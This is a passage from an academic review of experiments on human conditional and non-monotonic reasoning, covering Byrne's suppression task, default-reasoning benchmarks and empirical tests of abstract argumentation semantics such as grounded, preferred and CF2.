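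Neth and Beller also asked 30 other volunteers how confident they would be of q if they knew p, and of p if they knew q. Mentioning an additional condition lowered the average confidence in q given p from 53 to 40 per cent. Mentioning an alternative lowered confidence in p given q from 58 to 47 per cent. So the extra conditions change how sufficient or necessary p seems, even when people aren't asked to draw an inference.

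How often people withdraw an inference depends on the story. In *Suppression of Valid Inferences* (1994), Chan and Chua tested 120 undergraduates and 120 policemen. Their results fitted a model in which people's answers depend on how salient they find each premise, given what they already know. Cariani and Rips reviewed nine experiments in which, on average, about half of participants still accepted modus ponens after reading an additional condition. An alternative condition made almost no difference. They warn that there is much less evidence about the two invalid inferences.

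Cariani and Rips report that suppression also occurs under strict instructions, which suggests that participants were not simply judging what was likely. In their own experiments, they told students that a conclusion "logically follows" only if it must be true whenever the statements above it are true.

The answer options are a more serious worry. Someone who thinks "she will study late, provided the library is open" can't choose that answer in Byrne's format, where the closest option is "she may or may not". Kristien Dieussaert and colleagues tested this in 2000. They found suppression when the options concerned only the first conditional, as in Byrne's study, but none when they added options about the second.

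Byrne, Espino and Santamaría (1999), in *Counterexamples and the suppression of inferences*, found that suppression still occurred when participants produced their own conclusions. One conditional was "If Lisa met her friend then she went to a play", and the additional condition was having enough money. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because much depends on how the experimenter scores a qualified answer. An experimenter could score "She went to the play if she had enough money" as refusing the conclusion or as drawing a more careful one.

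In a student project, *The Suppression Task Revisited*, Trehan, Laloi and colleagues (2005) asked people to answer in their own words and explain their answers. They were looking for people who take "if the library stays open, she will study late" to mean that she studies there whenever it is open. Someone who reads it this way and learns that she is not studying late should conclude that the library is closed, but Byrne's options for modus tollens mention only the essay and so leave this answer out. Most answers fitted a closed-world account that allows for this reading. The project shows that some people understand the sentence this way, but ten participants are too few to show how many do.

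### Doubts about the first conditional

Mentioning the library's hours may make people doubt that she will be there because they wonder why the speaker mentioned them and decide that the library may well be closed. Bonnefon and Hilton (2002), in *The suppression of Modus Ponens as a case of pragmatic preconditional reasoning*, tested this explanation on 60 students in Toulouse. The students treated the premises as turns in a conversation and rated their confidence in the conclusion from 1 to 7. They then said whether the second speaker meant to convey that the additional condition might not hold. The library was one of five stories, and the second sentence had one of four wordings or was missing.

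| Second sentence, in the library story | Average confidence | Thought it conveyed doubt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.57 | (not asked) |
| If the library stayed open, she studied late there | 4.02 | 78% |
| If she did not study late there, the library did not stay open | 4.23 | 77% |
| If the library did not stay open, she did not study late there | 4.23 | 73% |
| If she studied late there, the library stayed open | 4.92 | 45% |

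The last two wordings are contrapositives and so equivalent in classical logic, but confidence was significantly higher with the last one, and it conveyed doubt to far fewer people. So logical content alone cannot explain how much confidence people lose.

Bonnefon and Hilton also compared people who read the same wording. Of those who read the usual wording, the 47 who thought the speaker was conveying doubt gave an average rating of 3.62. The other 13 gave an average of 5.46, which is close to the rating without any second sentence. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because participants answered the question about doubt after giving their rating, and some may have reported doubt to justify a low number. The experimenter watched to see that nobody went back and changed a rating, but that only rules out the question about doubt influencing the ratings.

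A 1995 experiment by Stevenson and Over, described by Bonnefon and Hilton, supports the same explanation without that weakness. Participants read that if John goes fishing he will have a fish supper, that if he catches a fish he will have a fish supper, and that he goes fishing. When they also read that John is always lucky when he goes fishing, suppression did not occur. The extra sentence removes the doubt about whether he will catch a fish but leaves both conditionals in place.

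These findings show that answers shift with context and suggest that doubt about the additional condition is a large part of the reason. They do not show whether people use a non-monotonic logic, because a reader who stops believing the first conditional would choose "she may or may not", and so would a reader who keeps it as a default but treats it as blocked by the possible closure.

Some non-monotonic logics also fail to predict the result. Byrne did not tell participants that the library was closed. In Reiter's default logic, the default that she studies late if she has an essay to write would still apply, because her studying late is consistent with what they were told. To predict suppression, a theory has to explain how the mere possibility that the library is closed can block the conclusion.

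According to Bonnefon and Hilton, Dieussaert and colleagues asked people how they reached their answers and found that only a minority merged the two conditionals into "if she has an essay and the library is open, she will study late". More often, people drew a provisional conclusion from the first conditional and then amended it in light of the second. This is the closest these experiments come to showing people withdraw a conclusion. But people may amend a conclusion because they have stopped trusting the first conditional, so the finding does not show that they still accepted it. Asking them directly whether they still accept it would not fully settle the question, since "yes" could mean that they accept it as true without exception or only as a rule of thumb.

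In *Suppression and Belief Revision, Two Sides of the Same Coin?*, Dieussaert, De Neys and Schaeken compare Byrne's design with one used to test inferences from single conditionals and one used to study how people revise their beliefs. Exceptions and alternatives influence people's answers in all three.

### Exceptions that nobody mentions

People also think of exceptions for themselves. Denise Cummins asked one group of people to list circumstances that would stop the antecedent of a conditional from bringing about the consequent, which psychologists call disabling conditions, or disablers. *Inference Suppression and Working Memory Capacity* (De Neys, Dieussaert and colleagues, 2004) gives two of the conditionals from the 1995 version of this work. People could think of many disablers for "If you put fertilizer on plants, then they grow well", but only a few for one about Tom leaving fingerprints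 on a glass that he holds in his bare hands. Other participants then judged inferences from these conditionals without seeing any disablers, and they rejected modus ponens more often for conditionals with many disablers.

In a further experiment, Wim De Neys and colleagues measured how many exceptions and alternatives each participant could recall for a set of causal conditionals, and a month later tested the same people's reasoning with those conditionals. Acceptance of modus ponens fell steadily with each additional exception a person had recalled, and acceptance of affirming the consequent fell with each additional alternative. The results for the other two inferences were less clear. A single exception is enough to show that a rule is not strictly true, so if people were only looking for one counterexample, further ones should have made no difference.

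De Neys and colleagues found that students with middling scores on a test of working memory, the capacity to hold and process information for a short time, were less willing to accept modus ponens than students with low or high scores. They tested 105 psychology students in Leuven, then gave them three of Byrne's modus ponens problems with additional conditions. The students rated each conclusion from 1 ("very certain that I cannot draw this conclusion") to 7. Three students were left out, and the rest were divided into three equal groups by memory score. Average ratings were 4.56 for the lowest group, 3.84 for the middle group and 4.67 for the highest. If better memory only helped people find more exceptions, ratings should have fallen steadily as memory scores rose.

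Their explanation is that people with little memory capacity find few disablers, people with more capacity find them and lose confidence, and people with the most capacity keep them out of mind because they see that the inference is valid. An earlier experiment supports this. When De Neys and colleagues gave participants a second task to do at the same time, people with low capacity accepted modus ponens more often and people with high capacity accepted it less often. If the high scorers had failed to think of exceptions, the extra work should not have made them more doubtful. Mentioning an additional condition still lowers ratings at every level of capacity, as De Neys and colleagues found when they compared the 105 students with 282 who had judged ordinary modus ponens problems. The two sets of conditionals were similar but not identical, so the size of the difference is only approximate.

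Neth and Beller's results fit less well with Cummins's. Some of their conditionals, like the one about money and the dress, had antecedents that were necessary but plainly not sufficient for the consequent. Yet people accepted modus ponens in 87 per cent of their answers to these. Over all the conditionals whose antecedents were not sufficient, people drew the two valid inferences 78 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for neutral conditionals, which was not a significant difference. Knowledge had a large effect only where it supported a definite conclusion. For conditionals like the one about the dress, people affirmed the consequent in 97 per cent of answers, reasoning in effect that if she bought the dress, she must have had the money.

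The instructions and answer formats may explain part of the difference. Neth and Beller offered three fixed answers, including "nothing follows". De Neys and colleagues, following Cummins, told people to judge by whatever criteria they thought relevant. They also used a seven-point scale, which can register a loss of confidence too small to change someone's choice among fixed answers.

Prompting people to look for exceptions increases suppression. Gómez Sánchez, Moreno Ríos and colleagues, in *Conditional content, explicit information and generating cases*, found some suppression when only the content of a conditional brought exceptions or alternatives to mind, and more when they also mentioned such cases and had participants think of concrete ones, for example that Ana met a friend but did not go to the theatre because the friend had to work. Stories can also suppress inferences from counterfactual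 conditionals, which concern what would have happened. *Causal conditionals and counterfactuals* reports an experiment in which 86 per cent of people drew modus ponens from a counterfactual on its own, but only 49 per cent did so when it came in a story with counterexamples. Modus tollens fell from 81 to 45 per cent, and the two invalid inferences did not change significantly. Each group had only about 20 members.

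Unlike many everyday conditionals, a true mathematical conditional has no disablers. For example, if m and n are both even, their sum is always even. There can still be alternatives, since 3 and 5 also have an even sum. In *Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content*, Braithwaite and Rafferty tested 84 undergraduates on conditionals like this one, telling them to use only the statements provided. Students who knew more algebra did better, even after the researchers controlled for how well they reasoned about everyday and made-up subjects. Knowledge can therefore make people more or less logical, depending on whether it supplies alternatives, which count against invalid inferences, or disablers, which count against valid ones.

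### Default problems

Classical logic gives a correct answer to each of Byrne's questions. For defaults, the closest thing to an answer key was a list of 25 "benchmark" problems that the computer scientist Vladimir Lifschitz published in 1989, with the answers that most AI researchers accepted based on their own intuitions. In *Human Benchmarks on AI's Benchmark Problems*, Elio and Pelletier (1993) gave versions of the first four problems to 80 psychology students.

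In one version, electric drills are normally in the utility cabinet, but a Craftsman drill is on the workbench. There is also a cordless Black & Decker drill, and the question is where it is. The benchmark answer is the cabinet, because one exception to a default should not affect other objects the default covers. Over all the problems, 59 per cent of answers agreed with the benchmark, 18 per cent were "can't tell", 10 per cent put the second object with the exception, and 14 per cent were something else.

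Agreement was highest, at 76 per cent, when students knew only that the exception was not in its usual place. It was lowest, at 45 per cent, when they knew where the exception was and that the two objects were alike in several ways. Elio and Pelletier examined the effect of similarity again with 69 students in *On Reasoning with Default Rules and Exceptions* (1996). In one problem, medical journals are usually in the health sciences library, but *Cardiac News* is in a reading room in the department of medicine, and students were asked where *Drug Developments* is. Some students learned nothing else. Others learned that both journals were Canadian monthlies with light-blue covers, and a third group learned that both were expensive, that copies often went missing and that graduate students used them every day. The table shows the percentages for this and three similar problems.

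| What the two objects share | Follows the default | Breaks the default | Other answer | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing stated | 70 | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| Superficial features | 54 | 18 | 25 | 3 |
| Features that could explain the exception | 45 | 19 | 15 | 21 |

The last group's caution seems reasonable. If theft and heavy use explain why one journal is in the reading room, they are also reasons to suspect that the other is there. The benchmark answer does not reflect this evidence, so departing from it is not clearly a mistake. Being influenced by the colour of the covers is harder to justify, though Elio and Pelletier suggest that some students may have found the supposedly irrelevant features relevant.

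In the 1993 experiment, students applied the default least often in a problem with two defaults. Heavy blocks are normally on the table and normally red. Block A is heavy but not on the table, and block B is heavy but not red. The benchmark answers are that A is red and B is on the table. Students may have reasoned that a block that is unusual in one way is likely to be unusual in others. Elio and Pelletier wrote that none of the AI models of the time would allow this. But System Z draws no conclusion about the colour of A or the position of B, just as it draws none about whether penguins have wings. The students' answers therefore give some support to Lehmann and Magidor, who used the example of a short Swede to defend drawing no conclusion in such cases.

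Half of the students in that experiment had to say what a robot should conclude instead of what they would conclude themselves. They answered "can't tell" more often than the other students on the two-default problem and one other, so people's views on how a machine should reason do not always match how they reason themselves.

Elio and Pelletier argue that the conclusions people draw set the standard for artificial reasoners in default reasoning, though not in deductive logic. Their argument is a fair criticism of benchmark answers that rest only on researchers' intuitions. But their standard would also make the light-blue covers relevant to where a journal is kept, and few designers would want a program to reason that way.

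Ford (2005), in *Human nonmonotonic reasoning*, reports three studies in which people found non-monotonic problems quite difficult, although it helped if they already knew which class was part of which. Giving precedence to the more specific class could not settle some of the problems. The expected response to these was "can't tell", but people could still give rational answers by noticing that one argument was logically stronger than the other.

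### The rules of System P

Experiments disagree about whether people follow the rules of System P. In one experiment with 88 participants, the answers supported the rules apart from reflexivity and left logical equivalence, which the researchers deferred to a further experiment. Another project tested five rules of this kind and found evidence for only one.

Such tests are hard to interpret, partly because "normally" is vague. Someone who takes it to mean "at least 85 per cent of the time" can break some of the rules without making an error, so breaking a rule may show only how that person understood the word.

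Niki Pfeifer and Gernot Kleiter avoided this difficulty by asking for probabilities. In four experiments published in 2005, they compared people's judgements with the upper and lower limits set by a probabilistic version of System P. For example, if q and r are each 90 per cent probable given p, the probability of "q and r" given p must lie between 80 and 90 per cent. They tested And, Or and left logical equivalence and found fairly good agreement. How much this supports System P depends on the numbers in each problem. With premises of 60 and 50 per cent, any answer from 10 to 50 per cent conforms to the And rule, so many people could meet the standard by guessing.

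## Experiments on how people judge attacked and defended arguments

The participants in Byrne's experiment had to decide for themselves whether the library's hours counted against the conclusion. In another kind of experiment, researchers give people several short arguments, some of which attack others, and ask which they accept. The researchers can then compare the answers with the arguments that are acceptable under each semantics.

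### Why defended arguments do not fully recover

The first such test of Dung's theory came from Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*. They approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai and gave them six sets of three arguments. This is one set, slightly reworded:

- A: The battery of Alex's car is not working, so the car will halt.
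- B: The car got a new battery today, so the battery is working.
- C: The garage was closed today, so the car did not get a new battery.

Participants saw argument A alone, then A with B, then all three arguments. Each time they rated A's conclusion from 1 ("certainly false") to 7 ("certainly true"). The average rating was 5.9 for A alone, 4.0 after B was added and 5.2 after C was added. If the attacks go only one way, with B attacking A and C attacking B, this is Dung's chain of three arguments, so A should be accepted, then rejected, then reinstated. The ratings moved in the predicted directions, but A's rating did not fully recover.

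A weak C probably does not explain this. A separate group of 18 people rated B's conclusion 5.1 on its own and 4.1 after C. The second rating is close to the middle of the scale, where we would expect a conclusion with nothing for or against it. Rahwan and colleagues suggest that participants set aside their own objections for the sake of the experiment until the experimenter raises one, and then begin to think of others. They conclude that software that argues with people should avoid raising an objection, even one it can answer well.

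Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen repeated the experiment online in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments* (2021). The 103 people who finished it gave A an average rating of 5.61 on its own and 5.21 after C. A second group saw all three arguments at once and rated A only once. If the drop came from people being surprised by an objection to an argument they had trusted, this group should have given higher ratings, but its average was 5.12. A third group first read general versions of the arguments, such as that a car will halt if its battery is not working. This should have made people cautious from the start, but they gave higher ratings at both stages, and the drop remained.

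These results are evidence against the idea that surprise matters. They are still compatible with the broader idea that an objection reminds people of other objections, because an objection could do this no matter when it appears.

Participants may also have seen different attacks from those the experimenters intended. A's premise is that the battery is not working and B's claim is that it is, so each contradicts the other. In *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, Cramer and Guillaume (2018) tested how 27 undergraduates and 14 researchers in formal argumentation understood the arguments from Dubai before running their own experiment. Only 17 per cent of the students and 44 per cent of the researchers treated the supposedly one-way attacks as one-way. Most thought that the arguments attacked each other.

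If all the attacks are mutual, there are two preferred extensions, {A, C} and {B}, so a cautious reasoner does not accept A even after C is added. This would explain the shortfall but not the rise from 4.0 to 5.2, because A is already in one of two preferred extensions when only A and B are present. If some people saw the attacks as one-way and others saw them as mutual, that would produce both the shortfall and the rise.

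Several theorists who want arguments to have degrees of acceptability hold that an argument nobody attacks is more acceptable than one whose attackers have all been defeated, and some cite the Dubai ratings as support. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues reply that the experiments compared an argument only with itself, before and after an attack, so the results could support at most a special case of the principle. They also doubt that such data can settle how people should argue. People reason badly about probabilities, for example, but this has not led anyone to give up probability theory.

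### What people add to the arguments

Some arguments in everyday disputes are about whom to trust. To test how people judge them, Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren's *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans* (2014) used a rule-based system that Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor had developed for legal reasoning, in which an argument can support giving one rule priority over another. The researchers recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 161 of them passed an English test and finished the experiment.

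Each person read one of eight short texts. In one, a politician called AAA says that citizens of Region X will be poorer if it becomes independent, and a financial expert, BBB, presents a document showing that they will not. The formal system favours BBB, because an expert is more trustworthy on this subject. A longer version adds that more recent research disputes the document, and the system then supports neither side. Similar pairs of texts covered a weather forecast, a used car and a romantic relationship. The table shows the percentage of readers who chose each answer.

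| Subject | Version | AAA is right | BBB is right | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Short | 5 | 50 | 45 |
| Politics | Short | 5 | 63 | 32 |
| Car | Short | 0 | 68 | 32 |
| Romance | Short | 13 | 69 | 19 |
| Weather | Longer | 16 | 21 | 63 |
| Politics | Longer | 21 | 11 | 68 |
| Car | Longer | 24 | 24 | 52 |
| Romance | Longer | 48 | 36 | 16 |

The most common answer agreed with the formal system in seven of the eight texts. Cerutti and colleagues attribute the deviations to what readers already knew or believed about the subjects. The short weather and car texts have the same logical form, but readers who could not decide about the weather mostly gave reasons specific to the subject, such as that forecasts are "notoriously inaccurate", while those who could not decide about the car mostly said they lacked information. These reasons are better evidence than the difference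 between 45 and 32 per cent, which is nine people out of 20 against seven out of 22. The longer romance text departs most from the prediction, but its objection also has a different logical form, so the subject may not be the cause.

People can also agree with the system's conclusion without following its reasoning. Nearly the same share of people sided with BBB in the short texts about the car and the relationship. But when Cerutti and colleagues asked how far people agreed that BBB was more trustworthy than AAA, the median answer on a seven-point scale was 6.5 for the car and 2 for the relationship. Most readers of the relationship text reached the predicted conclusion, but apparently not because they found BBB more trustworthy.

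People also disagree about which arguments attack which. *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (Polberg and Hunter, 2017) reports an exploratory experiment in which participants saw dialogues in five stages. At each stage, they said how much they agreed with each statement and why, and how the statements were related. The argument graphs based on their answers often differed from the intended ones, and some participants were sure that two statements were connected without knowing whether one attacked or supported the other.

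Some of the extra attacks that people saw can be explained as indirect attacks. If D attacks C, C attacks B and B attacks A, then D weakens A's defence, so a reader may see D as attacking A. People also saw support between statements, some of which was not defence against an attacker. Polberg and Hunter conclude that models need a separate relation of support. They also recommend using probabilities to represent which graph a person has in mind and how strongly the person believes each argument, because participants used more levels of agreement than accept, reject and undecided.

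Polberg and Hunter also observed that people relied on knowledge they might not disclose, and that new and correct information did not always change their minds. They present these findings as a basis for further work, not as proof. The findings still create a difficulty for every experiment of this kind, because a person whose answers do not fit the researcher's graph may have evaluated the arguments differently or may have had a different graph in mind.

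### Which semantics predicts best

The semantics all agree about the chain of three arguments, so comparing them requires graphs with cycles. In their second experiment, with 47 people, Rahwan and colleagues gave one group chains of three arguments and the other group sets of four, such as these:

- A: Cody does not fly, so Cody cannot escape by flying.
- B: Cody is a bird, so Cody flies.
- C: Cody is a rabbit, so Cody is not a bird.
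- D: Cody is a cat, so Cody is not a bird.

C and D conflict, but each defeats B. This is the structure of the parcel example, so A is in both preferred extensions but not in the grounded one.

Confidence in A recovered about equally in the two groups, and it made no detectable difference whether people thought C or D was the better argument. Rahwan and colleagues take this as evidence for preferred semantics. But the grounded extension also allows some recovery, since A goes from being defeated by an accepted argument to being undecided, and a seven-point scale does not show where "undecided" ends and "accepted" begins. The case for preferred semantics therefore depends on the recovery being equal, and with only about 23 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

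Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning on conflicting information*, give the full account of an experiment that avoided the scale. They asked 130 students at the University of Luxembourg to accept each argument, reject it or mark it undecided. The arguments came from sets that had worked well in pilot studies. In one set, an encyclopedia implies that a specimen is an enzyme, a 2006 article says it is not, and studies from Harvard and Oxford both correct the article but disagree about whether the enzyme is biologically active.

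For this set, every final answer about the encyclopedia and the article matched preferred semantics, as Cramer and Guillaume reported in 2018. The figure was 97.5 per cent for a similar set about a calculation tool and 67.5 per cent for one about news reports, which included a claim that Donald Trump had shot a lion. However, the Harvard and Oxford laboratories agree on the point that matters, that the substance is an enzyme, and the attack graph represents only their disagreement. So the students may have been persuaded because two laboratories said the same thing.

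Another graph separates preferred semantics from CF2, a semantics that Pietro Baroni and colleagues introduced in 2005. CF2 works like this:

1. Divide the arguments into clusters. Two arguments belong to the same cluster if a path of arrows leads from each to the other.
2. Take a cluster that no outside argument attacks, and choose a conflict-free set from it that could not gain another member without a conflict.
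3. Delete every argument outside the cluster that the chosen ones attack, then repeat the process with what is left.

Suppose that C attacks D, D attacks E, E attacks C, all three attack B, and B attacks A. Grounded and preferred semantics leave everything undecided. In CF2, we choose one of C, D and E. Each of them attacks B, so B is rejected and A is in every extension. However, CF2 does not require accepted arguments to be defended. If we choose C, no accepted argument attacks E, which attacks C.

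Only 25 students judged this graph, and all of them read the same set of arguments. Of their 50 final answers about A and B, 28 matched CF2, 6 matched preferred semantics and 16 matched neither. Some students may have rejected A because it relied on an encyclopedia from 1962.

Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in *Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks*, compared six semantics on 12 graphs with three to eight arguments each, 60 arguments in total. To keep general knowledge from influencing the answers, they asked 61 students to imagine an island with buried treasure and some dishonest inhabitants. Greg, for example, says that Hans is not trustworthy and that there is treasure in front of the well. Hans says that Irina is not trustworthy and that there is treasure behind the bridge. Each accusation counts as a one-way attack, and the questionnaire showed the graph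 next to the arguments. Students answered alone, discussed the arguments in groups of two to four and then answered again.

Two of the six semantics, stage and stage2, are new here. A stage extension is defined like a semi-stable one, except that it has to be conflict-free rather than complete. Like a CF2 extension, it therefore does not have to defend its members. Stage2 applies the same idea cluster by cluster. The table shows the percentage of final answers that each semantics predicted correctly.

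| Semantics | All 61 students | 49 coherent students | 27 of these who did not follow grounded semantics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 75.0 | 82.8 | 73.1 |
| CF2 | 75.5 | 82.2 | 79.8 |
| Preferred | 68.4 | 75.2 | 73.7 |
| Stage2 | 68.4 | 74.2 | 74.9 |
| Semi-stable | 62.8 | 68.1 | 65.8 |
| Stage | 62.8 | 67.1 | 67.0 |

Grounded and CF2 semantics predicted the answers best, with no significant difference between them. Students counted as coherent if more than 80 per cent of their answers obeyed rules that all six semantics share, such as rejecting any argument that an accepted one attacks. Cramer and Guillaume think that 22 of the coherent students used a simple strategy of marking an argument undecided whenever there was any reason for doubt, while the other 27 reasoned in a more demanding way that CF2 describes well.

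The grounded score is hard to interpret because grounded semantics leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided. A person who always ticked "undecided" would agree with it on 80 per cent of the arguments without reading them. In the last column, by contrast, the selection of students lowers the grounded score, because the group of 27 includes only students who gave at least one coherent answer that grounded semantics did not predict. CF2's lead over the other four is less open to this objection.

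Grounded semantics did much worse in Luxembourg, where it predicted 49 per cent of final answers. Cramer and Guillaume suggest that the harder graphs and the fictional setting pushed more people towards "undecided". The content may matter as well, because it is reasonable to doubt what two islanders say about a third if they accuse each other of lying. Two laboratories that disagree about a detail can still be trusted on what they agree on.

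### A semantics designed to fit the answers

CF2 predicted the 27 students' answers badly for one graph, which contained a cycle of six arguments. In the cycle, a attacks b, b attacks c, and so on up to f, which attacks a. The preferred extensions, {a, c, e} and {b, d, f}, are the natural choices. CF2 also allows {a, d}, because every other argument conflicts with a or d. This is odd because it leaves out c even though a defeats c's only attacker, b.

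Cramer and van der Torre (2019), in *SCF2*, changed CF2 to prevent this. SCF2 first deletes any argument that attacks itself, then works through the clusters as CF2 does. But the set it chooses from a cluster must also contain every argument that has no attacker in the set, provided neither the argument nor any of its attackers is in an odd cycle. This rules out {a, d}, which omits c. Deleting self-attacking arguments also stops the unreliable witness from blocking the alibi of the murder suspect Alex.

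Cramer and van der Torre propose the further condition as one of two principles. The other is that removing an argument that every extension attacks should not change the extensions, because nobody would put forward such an argument in a debate. They prove that SCF2 satisfies both principles, and that none of nine established semantics does.

On the graph with the cycle of six, 60 per cent of the 27 students' judgements agreed with SCF2 and 33 per cent with CF2. But over the whole experiment, SCF2's lead over CF2 and grounded semantics was not significant. The students' answers are a poor test of SCF2, because Cramer and van der Torre knew them when they proposed it. *An argumentation semantics for rational human evaluation of arguments*, the later journal version, cites the same experiments, so SCF2 still needs to be tested against people's judgements of new graphs.

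Cramer and Guillaume point out that semantics like CF2, in which arguments need not defend themselves, violate closure under strict rules in frameworks such as ASPIC+. Using such semantics to better predict people's answers would therefore mean giving up a requirement that most designers want to keep.

### Instructions, graphs and group discussion

The students in Luxembourg and the treasure hunters received worked examples before they began. In these examples, an unattacked argument was accepted and the argument it attacked was rejected, while two arguments that attacked each other were both undecided. The examples taught rules shared by all the semantics that the researchers compared, so they favoured none of them. Agreement on simple graphs therefore shows that people can apply these rules to a chain of arguments, but not that they would use them without instruction.

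The graph may also have helped. Every treasure hunter saw one, and every student in Luxembourg drew one before judging the arguments. Neither experiment included people who worked without a graph, so we cannot tell how much difference it made. The students in Luxembourg did not simply read their answers off their drawings, since Guillaume and colleagues found that CF2 predicted 72 per cent of their final answers when applied to the intended graphs, but only 64 per cent when applied to each student's own drawing. Drawing the arrows may still have made students look for conflicts they would otherwise have missed.

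Guillaume and colleagues had students discuss their answers because groups often do better than individuals on logical problems. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber cite this finding, among others, in support of their argumentative theory, published in 2011. They claim that human reasoning evolved to produce arguments that persuade others and to evaluate the arguments that others produce. If so, people should be biased towards their own side when they look for arguments but more demanding when they judge someone else's. A group that discusses a problem can then correct mistakes that its members would make alone.

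The results from Luxembourg fit this prediction. Students drew 64 per cent of the intended attacks before the discussion and 80 per cent afterwards. The share of answers that CF2 predicted rose from 60 to 72 per cent. But everyone took part in a discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second try. Guillaume and colleagues acknowledge that conformity may also have played a part. They had told students that there was one correct response and asked each group to reach a consensus if it could, so some students may have adopted the majority's view even though they gave their final answers privately.

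Even a clear benefit from discussion would be weak evidence about why reasoning evolved. If it had evolved to help individuals plan, groups would probably still do better, because several people notice more mistakes than one. People also reason alone about matters that nobody disputes, such as how to cross a river. Mercier and Sperber's best reply is that the bias toward looking only for evidence on one side hinders someone who wants to find the truth alone but helps someone who wants to win an argument. A critic can answer that the bias may come from saving effort, since reasons for what we already believe are the easiest to find.

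None of these experiments can settle that dispute, because no participant had a side to defend. The theory also doesn't favour any of the semantics, since people who evolved to argue might either accept or doubt A when three of its defenders attack each other in a circle. Evidence that people judge others' arguments fairly would support part of the theory. According to the publisher's summary of Pruś (2026), *Jak krytycznie analizować argumenty?*, over 100 argumentation researchers rated the same ten arguments very similarly despite their different worldviews, and some could not name the method they had used. But these specialists may have learned to set their own views aside.

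## Formal models compared with people's answers

Byrne's library experiment has become a standard test for formal models of conditional reasoning, because a model has to explain twelve results (four inferences in each of three groups) with a single set of assumptions. Dieussaert and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2000, and Dietz Saldanha and Kakas list both sets of results. Each cell of the table gives Byrne's percentage, then the one from 2000.

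| Conditionals | Modus ponens | Modus tollens | Affirming the consequent | Denying the antecedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay only | 96 / 88 | 92 / 69 | 71 / 53 | 46 / 49 |
| Essay and textbook | 96 / 93 | 96 / 69 | 13 / 16 | 4 / 22 |
| Essay and open library | 38 / 60 | 33 / 44 | 54 / 55 | 63 / 49 |

In both experiments an additional condition suppressed the valid inferences, and an alternative condition suppressed the invalid ones. But the figures from the two experiments differ by nearly 13 points on average, so a model that closely matched one would not closely match the other. Byrne also reported only the share of people who drew each inference, not how the rest divided between the other two answers. So where 46 per cent denied the antecedent, we can't tell whether that was the most common answer.

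### Cognitive Argumentation

Dietz Saldanha and Kakas start from the idea that people reach a conclusion by finding an argument for it and defending that argument against others. Their model, Cognitive Argumentation, gives arguments different strengths, as ASPIC+ does, but takes its argument schemes from psychology. People can build arguments from:

- Facts, meaning whatever the experimenter has stated, such as that the student has an essay.
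- Hypotheses. For anything that the problem brings to mind, a person can suppose that it is true or that it is false.
- Conditional steps. A sufficient condition supports the step from p to q, and a necessary condition supports the step from not-p to not-q.

How someone understands a condition determines which inference steps they can take. Having an essay to write is sufficient for studying late, and a reader who sees only that conditional may think the essay is necessary too. Once a textbook is mentioned as another reason to study late, the essay no longer seems necessary. An open library is necessary for studying late there but not sufficient, since nobody studies late just because the library is open.

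Facts outrank anything that contradicts them. Hypotheses are outranked by anything that contradicts them except the opposite hypothesis, which has equal rank. An inference from a missing necessary condition outranks an inference from a sufficient condition, because a student cannot study in a closed library, however motivated. A set of arguments can defend itself against an opposing set if one of its parts outranks a conflicting part of the opposing set, or if no part of the opposing set outranks any part of it. A conclusion is plausible if some set of arguments for it can defend itself against every attack. It is definite if it is plausible and its negation is not.

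When the essay conditional is the only one given, modus ponens yields the definite conclusion that she will study late. The argument for this conclusion combines the fact that she has an essay with the step from having an essay to studying late in the library. The best counterargument supposes that she has no essay and infers that she will not study late. It uses the stronger kind of step, but it fails because its hypothesis contradicts a fact.

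Mentioning the library's hours makes the reader aware that it may not be open. This allows a new counterargument, which uses the hypothesis that the library is closed to conclude that she will not study late. No fact contradicts that hypothesis, and the step from the closed library to not studying late has priority over the step from the essay to studying late. The original argument therefore can't be defended on its own. It can be defended with the added hypothesis that the library is open, because opposite hypotheses are equally strong. The counterargument can also be defended, because its step is stronger. Both conclusions are plausible and neither is definite, which corresponds to the answer "she may or may not study late". Reiter's default logic did not give this result.

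The same distinction is meant to explain why people in one group disagree. Dietz Saldanha and Kakas suggest that the 38 per cent who still drew modus ponens probably never constructed the rival argument. For denying the antecedent with one conditional, people who read the essay as necessary have a strong argument that she will not study late, so that conclusion is definite for them. People who read it as merely sufficient can only suppose that she will or that she won't, so both conclusions are plausible. Once the textbook is mentioned, nobody should read the essay as necessary, and the inference should disappear.

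Modus tollens is harder for the model to account for. If she will not study late, there is a strong argument that she has no essay, and mentioning the library's hours adds nothing that can defeat it. The model as described so far therefore predicts no suppression, although only 33 per cent of Byrne's third group drew the inference. To account for this, Dietz Saldanha and Kakas suppose that many participants switched to looking for an explanation of her absence. "The library is closed" then competes with "she has no essay" as an explanation, and neither is definite.

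Dietz and Kakas (2023), in *Unifying Abduction and Deduction through Argumentation*, treat this explanatory reasoning in the same way as the rest. They allow inferences from an observation to whatever would explain it, and assume that explanations of the same observation usually exclude each other. Seeing a party supports both "it's a birthday" and "it's an anniversary", and each counts against the other. Similarly, an essay and a textbook are competing explanations of why she is in the library, so affirming the consequent fails in the second group. A student can have both, but Dietz and Kakas reply that a particular visit usually has one reason. When she is absent, "no essay" and "no textbook" can both be part of one explanation. This is why an alternative condition suppresses affirming the consequent but not modus tollens.

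This neatly explains a real asymmetry in the data, but the model has several parameters that the modeller has no independent way to set. These include how many people read the essay as necessary, how many look for explanations, and how many think of an unmentioned reason for her visit. To explain why Byrne's figure for modus tollens was 92 per cent and the later one 69, Dietz Saldanha and Kakas suppose that more people in the later experiment were looking for explanations, but nobody measured this.

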